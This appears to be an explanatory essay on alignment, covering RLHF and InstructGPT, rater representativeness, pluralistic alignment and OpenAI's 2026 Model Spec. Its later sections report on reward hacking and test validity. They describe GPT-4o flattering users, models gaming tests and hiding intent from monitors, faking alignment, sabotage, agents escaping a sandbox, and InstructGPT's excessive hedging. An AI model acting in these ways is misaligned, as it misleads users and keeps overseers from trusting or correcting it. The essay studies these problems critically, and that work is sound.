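Companies that trained chatbots routinely paid people to judge answers, although studies with people may have been expensive for academics. The companies used the method that Christiano and colleagues had tried on simulated robots in 2017. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI created InstructGPT by applying this method to GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of web text.

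### From comparisons to a product

About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons, one for each pair. From these comparisons a second network, the reward model, learned to give every answer a score, *r*. Training minimised the average of

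−log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(other answer)),

where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*)) gives the predicted chance that a person picks the first answer, as in the 2017 method.

In the last step the language model answered about 31,000 customers' prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise

*r*(answer) − β log(π(answer) ÷ π₀(answer)).

Here π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this step. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, which limits the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured later that year.

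The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible.

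Ouyang and colleagues called next-word prediction a "misaligned" objective because it differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. By then InstructGPT was the default on the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented this as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. The word "aligned", which MIRI had kept for smarter-than-human machines in 2014, now also described a model that summarised documents for paying customers.

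*The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, objected that alignment work often turns into "product development in disguise" and compared human feedback to focus groups. Commercial motives don't show that the method fails, since users also benefit when a model makes up fewer facts. The essay's better point is that raters can reward a chatbot for sounding good without changing its capabilities, which were the source of the original worry about catastrophe. Ouyang and colleagues had acknowledged that their work did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

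### Where the error lies

InstructGPT hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility about what the model knew, and the reward model had learned to reward hedging in general.

An alignment researcher would probably look for the fault in the reward model, which rewarded caution even where the facts were plain, and in the optimisation that exploited this. A fairness researcher would start with the instruction and ask who decided how cautious a good answer should be. Better training data could correct the answer about the pumpkin, but it couldn't settle how much caution is right when people disagree.

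Ouyang and colleagues were open about whose preferences the model had learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and OpenAI had chosen them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. They saw only the customers' prompts and had to guess what the customers wanted. Most of these customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The contractors put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so OpenAI trained the model on a slightly different standard from the one it used to judge it.

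Any two contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time. This could mean that every comparison split them about 84 to 16, because 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. It could also mean that they were unanimous on 46 per cent of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, in which case more than half the comparisons would have had no generally preferred answer for the model to learn. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the training data could not show where people disagreed.

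Optimisation can then almost eliminate the answer that a minority of raters prefer. Suppose three-quarters of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score A higher by log 3, or about 1.1. If the language model was at first equally likely to give either answer, the best policy with β at 1 gives A 75 per cent of the time. With β at 0.2, it gives A 99.6 per cent of the time, so the quarter of raters who prefer B almost never see it, even though the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly.

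### Averaging two groups

The choice of raters matters even when nothing goes wrong in training. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot whether a nine-year-old can walk to school alone, and two groups of raters might score three possible answers from 1 to 7.

| Answer | Group A | Group B | Average, equal groups | Average, 80% from group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5.8 |
| It depends on the roads | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
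| No | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2.2 |

When the groups are the same size, "It depends on the roads" has the best average, though neither group ranks it first. That answer may be a sensible compromise, or useless to a parent who already knows the roads. If group A supplies more than two-thirds of the raters, "Yes" wins, so the company can change the answer by hiring different raters, even if nobody changes their mind.

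Comparisons lose still more information, because they don't record how strongly people feel. Group A prefers "Yes" to "It depends" by 2 points and group B prefers "It depends" to "Yes" by 4, but each rater's preference counts as one vote. If the groups are equal in size, every pair of answers ties. If group A makes up 60 per cent of raters, "Yes" wins both its comparisons and gets the highest reward, even though "It depends" has the higher average rating, 5 to 4.6.

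Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text affects that group most. Someone has to choose that weight, as with the penalty in a fairness constraint.

### Whose opinions the models gave

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models made by OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the models' answers with those of the public and of 60 groups within it. A perfect match scores 1, and a near miss earns partial credit. If everyone surveyed chose "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always chose the next answer down would score 0.67, and one that always chose "not at all" would score 0.

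On most topics the models matched the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Scores for two OpenAI models suggest that human feedback made the match worse.

| Political group | davinci, without feedback training | text-davinci-003, with feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
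| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The model trained with feedback was further from every group, and furthest from conservatives. All nine models represented some groups poorly, including Mormons, widowed people and people aged 65 or over. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually helped, but only modestly.

Part of the fall may come from the newer model's certainty rather than from different opinions. If 60 per cent of people answer yes to a question and 40 per cent answer no, a model that picks either answer at random scores 0.9, while one that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6. The newer model behaved somewhat like the second, expressing more than 99 per cent approval of Joe Biden. The companies had not fully described their training, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. Santurkar and colleagues warned developers not to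 treat the score as a target, since an exact match with public opinion is not always desirable.

Later work looked beyond the United States. In 2023 Esin Durmus and other Anthropic researchers used international surveys and found that a model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to take another country's point of view, the model changed its answers, sometimes towards stereotypes. In 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. It links each rating to the rater's background, so a developer can at least see whose judgments an average combines.

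### Asking the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using a written list of principles. This replaces many human raters, so it becomes important who writes the list. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2024 FAccT paper, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. The researchers kept the principles that drew support from people with differing opinions. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's.

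The model with the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Public participation therefore need not make a model less useful. But because the researchers selected principles that people agreed on, we can learn less from the experiment about what to do when the public is divided. People outside the United States also had no vote, although they use the technology too.

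Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways to do so. If a parent asks about the walk to school, a model could set out all the reasonable views, answer according to values the parent has chosen, or give each answer as often as people in the population would. The first option requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. The second may only confirm what the parent already thinks. The third reflects the public fairly across many conversations, but the advice an individual parent gets would depend on chance. LaCroix (2026) explains in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a related method, jury learning, models each rater separately so that dissenting judgments remain visible.

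Adam Dahlgren Lindström, Roel Dobbe and colleagues doubted that better feedback could be enough. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), they argued that the three goals in the title conflict. A friendly, humanlike chatbot may be easier to use, for example, but it can mislead people about what they are talking to. They also argued that training on feedback from people or AI cannot capture the complexity of human ethics, and they wanted developers to rely more on institutions to make systems safe.

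Both sides agree on some of this. Ouyang and colleagues had already written that no system can match everyone's preferences, and claimed only to have aligned a model with a particular group for a particular use. LaCroix shares much of the critique but regards human feedback as a practical way to reduce misalignment, and says institutions should supplement it. Conflicting goals are not a decisive objection either, because people expect doctors to be both honest and kind and accept that this takes judgment. The critique is strongest against companies that describe their raters' preferences as "human values".

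### Misalignment as a matter for institutions

LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, presented the fuller institutional argument at FAccT in 2026. It uses the economic idea of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Delegation to an AI system can go wrong because the objective is a poor proxy, because people cannot see or check what the system does, or because the principals want different things. An employer might choose the wrong target for a hiring model, be unable to tell how it ranks people, or be satisfied with a model that treats applicants badly.

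Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If the employer consults applicants about the objective, for example, the objective becomes harder to write down. LaCroix expects alignment to get more difficult as systems become more general and affect more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its task was narrow and exact and few people had conflicting interests in it.

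On this account, a system is aligned only to some degree and for some people, so nobody can solve alignment permanently and institutions have to manage it. Regulators and liability law can restrict what companies optimise. Audits and incident reports can spread information, and public consultation can widen the set of people whose interests count.

LaCroix also claims that for complex aims nobody can measure misalignment even in principle, because a good measure of the gap would already be a better proxy. That goes too far, because people can find out that a proxy is bad without knowing what the perfect one would be. Obermeyer and colleagues had no complete measure of patients' needs, but their records of illness were good enough to expose a serious error and largely correct it.

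Institutions can also manage a system only while people can still correct it. An employer can replace a hiring model after a bad audit, but Soares and Fallenstein worried about a machine that would resist correction, and no consultation could repair that failure afterwards. LaCroix's conclusion is therefore more convincing for hiring than for loss of control, where the technical problem has to be solved beforehand, at least well enough that people can still correct the system.

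### Three meanings of alignment

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several aims. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three of these aims in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML.

| Meaning | What has to be aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | Systems in actual use | An outside standard of what is good for society |
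| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a very powerful AI optimises for | Goals that do not lead to a takeover |

They place InstructGPT under task reliability. A recommender that maximises clicks exactly as its owner intended would also be reliable in this sense, but would fail on social judiciousness if it made people addicted or polarised.

Jha and colleagues also argue that these aims compete. Some harms come from incompetence, as when a chatbot repeats false claims from its training text, while others come from competence aimed at the wrong thing, with AI takeover as the extreme case. Researchers who worry about misinformation want models that make up fewer facts, but those who worry about takeover may object because a better-informed model could be better at deceiving its overseers or deliberately doing badly in safety tests.

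This is an empirical question, and Jha and colleagues list it among those for future research. InstructGPT provides a little evidence against a strong version of the claim. Its training roughly halved the rate of invented information, using less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data of GPT-3's original training. OpenAI thought this training mostly drew out abilities the model already had, so reducing this harm apparently did not require a much more capable model. But GPT-3 was too weak to scheme against anyone, so the result may not carry over to later models.

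The argument also covers fewer cases than it might seem to. The health-care algorithm predicted cost well, and it caused harm because cost was the wrong target. The remedy was a different target, and people worried about takeover would have no reason to object to that. When a model really is incompetent, developers can often make a narrow repair. If a clinic's model had learned a shortcut, for example, more training data from group B would help without teaching the model anything about its overseers. The remedies conflict mainly when developers address incompetence by making a model more capable in general.

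The same paper gives a stronger example. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers might train a model to keep this reasoning inoffensive. The model's measured behaviour would improve, but the model might learn to hide what it intends, which would make a dangerous model harder to detect. Both effects could occur whatever happened to the model's general ability.

Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal can unite aims that sometimes conflict. But conflicting aims can still serve one ideal, as when a car designer trades crash protection against weight to build a good car. The conflicts show that someone must weigh the aims against each other. Jha and colleagues also accept that filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models can serve more than one aim, but they reply that anyone who expects broad agreement should provide evidence for it.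 Anyone who expects broad conflict should do the same, since nobody has counted how often remedies clash.

One of their practical proposals is for conferences to review different kinds of alignment work separately, with specialists for each. This would help a reviewer who knows fairness but not deception, or the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the fields divide the work this cleanly, they can miss problems that involve both and may reinvent each other's ideas. Human feedback is one such problem. A specialist in reward models might never ask who the raters were, and a specialist in representation might overlook how optimisation turns a majority preference among raters into near unanimity in the model's answers.

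### The 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI addressed the question of whose intent counts in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, organises the document around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wanted models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining subject to human oversight.

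Some of these intentions have more authority than others. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had already seen one difficulty with serving customers this way, since a customer may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform when those people do not want to.

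Under the Spec, a model should do more than obey instructions literally. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat what it predicts the user will eventually want as a decision the user has made. In Gabriel's terms, the model takes account of informed preferences but leaves the user to act on them. This avoids some paternalism, but a user who still wants something foolish after careful thought will usually get it.

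People who give the model no instructions have a weaker position. If an employer uses a model to sort job applications, the chain of command includes the employer but not the applicants. In LaCroix's terms, the applicants have a stake in the system without any authority over it. The Spec protects them through its limits on harm and its value of care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected, but OpenAI decides how much protection they get.

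One revision concerns side effects, the problem in the old example of the robot and the vase. Mowshowitz reports that users can now override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, which was previously among the rules that only OpenAI could set. He regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference. Side effects can hurt people other than the user, so the user is not necessarily the right person to waive the protection.

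Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully meet the new Spec and that it was exploring ways to train them on the principles.

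## Reward hacking and the validity of tests, 2025 and 2026

In a well-known failure in April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, which its Model Spec at the time explicitly discouraged. Part of the training had rewarded answers that users liked, and a test before release found that users liked the new version.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million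 people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

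An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If feedback has 20 per cent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If a change moves another 15 per cent of the weight to feedback, the candid answer still wins, by 6.95 to 6.4. Two such changes together make the flattering answer win by 7 to 6.5, but a team that tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong, because the candid answer wins after either one alone.

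Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and gave the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one. Both results looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

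### Reward hacking or bad measurement

An alignment researcher would read this as reward hacking. Training kept pushing the model towards answers that earned approval, even after approval stopped tracking usefulness. If that is right, more training on the same signals should have made the flattery worse, and a more capable model might have flattered people less noticeably. The remedies are to rebalance the signals, limit how hard training pushes on them, and look for high-scoring answers that careful readers dislike.

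A fairness researcher who had worked on measurement would start with the thumbs-up button, which records that someone liked an answer when they read it. A person about to resign in anger may like being told to go ahead, but regret it a week later. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On this reading, the mistake could do harm even without any training, because a company that chose between two finished models by asking which one users liked could pick the more flattering one. The remedy is to decide what a good answer should do for people, then check the thumbs-up ratings against independent evidence, such as what the same users think a month later. The check should also cover people in distress separately, since an average over all users could hide what happens to them.

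OpenAI's account partly supports both readings. The new reward signal fits the first, and the decision to release fits the second, because the trial with users measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up signal and so was unlikely to show that immediate approval was the wrong aim. The clinic's test on new patients had the same defect. OpenAI could have found out how much each problem contributed by varying the amount of training while keeping the signals fixed, and by comparing users' immediate ratings with later ones, but its account includes neither comparison.

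The company's fixes also came from both sides. It said it would refine its training methods, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results were good. The last change may matter most, because a sycophancy test covers only the kinds of flattery its designers thought of. If developers train a model against the test, it may learn to pass and still flatter people in other ways.

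### Cheating learned in training

Flattery can be hard to distinguish from warmth. Cheating on a programming task is easier to identify, because a program either solves the problem or only appears to. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on such tasks. They told a model about ways to cheat, through invented documents or prompts, and trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also cooperated with malicious users, faked agreement with its trainers' aims, and attempted sabotage when working as a coding agent. The training was not designed to reward any of these other behaviors.

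Standard safety training made the model behave well in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who had run only the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. What it learned therefore depended on how the training presented the cheating as well as on the reward.

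MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected the environments, so their results show what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often it does so in ordinary training. Penalising a model for writing about its cheating would not help developers learn how often this happens. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents with a reward that depended partly on a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong training, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

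### Cheating that spreads between agents

By 2026 developers often ran many agents together, each able to read the others' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads between such agents. In 17 experiments, agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

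Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments, cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

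In later rounds, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which the system had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

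Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it could see a cheat that the test accepted.

An accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that the system permits it. Vaid separated these two effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission mattered. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled rejected, so the method mattered too. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied an accepted one.

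The effect did not last in every setting. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from one planted cheat to 30 per cent of agents on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

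All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The experimenter planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four-fifths of the 20,111 agent sessions used a single model. The agents were not being trained, so no reward changed their behaviour. They had a written rule and a record that contradicted it, much like the new employees at the insurance company Kerr described, who learned from their colleagues that overpaying was safe.

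It is harder to tell whether cheating spread between agents in a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The messages may have spread the cheating, as in Vaid's networks, or the board may have gathered agents who were cheating anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Vaid could separate the two explanations because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

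### How cheating distorts test results

Cheating also makes tests of other abilities less trustworthy. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, describes an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1 per cent of the time. In the other passes, they looked up published solutions, read the answer from the testing system's own files, or avoided solving the problem in some other way.

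Whether a pass that relied on a published solution counts as an error depends on what the test is for. If the test is meant to measure how much damage a model could do to systems with known weaknesses, searching may be a fair method, because a real attacker may also look up a published solution. If it is meant to measure whether the model can break into a system that nobody has broken into before, the pass rate was about 60 per cent too high. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which of these the test measured.

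Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more with the added instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system.

Some researchers have responded by designing tests in which cheating is easy to detect. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) built known loopholes into coding tasks so that a program can recognise when an agent uses one. *Countdown-Code* lets a model either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the code that checks the answer, and scores the two separately. The DeepMind gridworlds of 2017 used the same idea. With these designs, researchers can reliably count how often agents use the planted loopholes,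 but an agent may find others.

### Evaluation as measurement

Fairness researchers gave a more general response. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) extended to generative AI the approach that Jacobs and Wallach had applied to fairness. The group included Barocas and Chouldechova, who had earlier worked on hiring models and COMPAS. The group divided measurement into four levels: a broad idea, a precise definition of it, an instrument such as a set of test questions, and the resulting scores. In an earlier version, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) observed that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the idea to the instrument, skipping the definition. Two tests of "safety" may then disagree because they measure different things, and nobody can tell from the scores that this is the reason.

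Writing the definition down also lets people without technical training take part, since a nurse or a teacher can argue about what counts as a harmful answer without knowing how a model works. But it takes time, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A company that wants to measure carefully has to do most of that work before a release is ready.

Reviews of existing benchmarks suggest the problem is widespread. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored results, any of which could undermine the conclusions.

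Many tests now use another language model to judge the answers. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that this practice has spread faster than the evidence for it. Researchers usually defend a model judge by showing that its scores correlate with people's, which helps only if the people's scores are sound. If people and the model both prefer longer answers, for instance, their scores will agree but be wrong.

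Chehbouni and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with SummEval, a popular collection of summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. Later researchers asked model judges to rate one summary at a time or to choose between two, with scales that ran to 3 or to 100. They did not always give the judge the original definition of fluency, and in one set of instructions they confused bad writing with disfluency, a speech disorder. Because the procedures differ so much, a high correlation between the human and model ratings is difficult to interpret. Model judges also tend to mix up qualities they should rate separately, such as fluency and relevance.

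The objection applies to several of the studies above. Vaid had a program flag possible cheats and language models check them. After the first experiment, the models confirmed nearly every flag, but the program and the models used the same written definition, so their agreement does not show that the definition was right. The conclusions probably hold, because cheating on a faulty test leaves clear traces in the code. A judge that rates honesty or kindness has much less evidence to work with.

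### Checking one safety benchmark

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened in December 2026, includes a benchmark that would suit this kind of check. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It tests each model repeatedly on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and averages the results. Across 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

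The check would begin with the definition. Faisal describes three kinds of behaviour that meet it: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Amodei and colleagues would have called that a negative side effect, since the agent did free the space. Counting side effects along with tampering may be sensible, but a buyer who wants to know whether an agent will fake its results needs the two reported separately.

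The next step would be to compare the 25 scenarios with the work that agents do. Developers could list the shortcuts they have seen in use and mark which ones the scenarios cover. Repeating a scenario reduces the effect of chance but does not add a new kind of situation. The average can also hide a concentrated problem, because a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 0.8 per cent.

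A low score might have causes other than honesty. The agent may be unable to carry out the cheat, which testers could check by permitting the shortcut and seeing whether the agent can take it. It may also recognise that it is in a test, which they could check by hiding similar scenarios among real tasks.

The scores should also agree with those from other sound tests, and here the evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs (margin of error 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), more often than four OpenAI models. In Vaid's experiments it never cheated after being shown an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model became much more likely to. But Vaid used older OpenAI models, and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The ranking could therefore depend on the model's version or on the setting. Even when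 gpt-5.6-luna was shown an empty record, its cheating rate was zero in one of Vaid's team experiments and 33 per cent in another, so a single number may not describe a stable trait.

Finally, the check would cover what people do with the scores and whether the scores predict incidents in real use. Testing the prediction requires a count of tasks as well as incidents. If customers choose models by their place on the tracker, developers will have a reason to train for the tracker, though Gray Swan makes that harder by keeping its scenarios private. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, so an outside group would be better placed to carry out the check.

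Despite these doubts, a difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is still meaningful. The doubts matter much more when choosing between two models at 1 and 4 per cent.

### Organisations and incidents

A valid test still has to affect what a company does. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update to a good report on a service outage. The account describes a faulty decision process as well as a faulty model. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue that AI developers should study such processes the way safety engineers study crashes and explosions. Abigail Jacobs, who had developed the measurement framework with Wallach, was a co-author.

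Kroll and colleagues object that benchmarks for bias, safety or alignment test one component, while accidents often come from how components, people and incentives interact. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the space shuttle *Challenger*'s rubber seals were a risk, but the organisation did not act on it. Boeing told regulators that a new control system for the 737 MAX had worked well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways. Kroll and colleagues say the developers of the health-care algorithm likewise worried about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy concealed it.

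OpenAI fits this pattern because it disregarded its testers' unease. The argument has a weakness common in studies of disasters, though, because many organisations rush their work and discourage bad news without causing a disaster. Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI", which is harder to accept after MacDiarmid's results. Even a well-run company would need to know that its coding agent was inclined to sabotage, and it would have to test the agent itself to find out.

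Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 public reports of AI harming children or putting them at risk. The harms occurred more often alongside misuse, weak governance or an unsuitable setting than alongside defects in a model. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. Nobody had been required to check the image first. In another, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues note that such a relationship can be harmful even if no single message looks dangerous, so a test that rates answers one at a time could miss the harm.

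The proportions are less certain than the individual cases. Public reports over-represent incidents that journalists and courts notice, and the two people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately on the type of failure. They also recorded one main failure per incident, the one closest to the harm, which gives more weight to misuse and poor supervision than to earlier choices, such as a company's decision to train a chatbot to keep people talking.

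### Early predictions

Bostrom and Soares had expected a machine to understand what people meant and pursue the score regardless. The agents that broke a rule written in their instructions give this some support. The shift from web searches to probing the test system also fits Soares's warning that each prohibition would rule out only one method. But unlike the single-minded optimiser in Bostrom's examples, the same model usually obeyed the rule when alone and broke it when the record showed that the system tolerated cheating. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had wanted machines that could learn a community's norms from what it punishes, and these agents came close to doing that in a community with bad norms.

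The idea that more capable systems do more damage with a flawed objective has weaker support. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were among the most capable models on Gray Swan's tracker and among those that cheated least. Their developers may have trained them harder against cheating, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability, but it does show that stronger models do not always cheat more. The theorems about proxies had not described the spread from cheating to sabotage in Anthropic's experiment. Hubinger and colleagues came closer when they warned that a model might learn a goal different from the one its training rewards.

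Fairness researchers had warned that a test with the same flaw as the training data would not reveal the flaw, and the GPT-4o update is a clear example. The release decision and the Baltimore case support their claim that harm depends on the institution around a model. Their most distinctive prediction, that errors fall more heavily on some groups than others, remains largely untested for reward hacking. OpenAI did not report whether flattery harmed some users more than others. Gray Swan lists reward hacking under loss of control, which it treats as a catastrophic risk, and lists bias under general risks.

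An agent that processes benefit claims could both hack its reward and treat people unfairly. If its score depended on how many claims it closed, it might reject claims with missing documents instead of asking for the documents, and people without a fixed address would lose out more often than others. Counting these rejections would show how often the agent cheated, but finding out who was harmed would require comparing rejection rates between groups, which would not by itself reveal the cheating.
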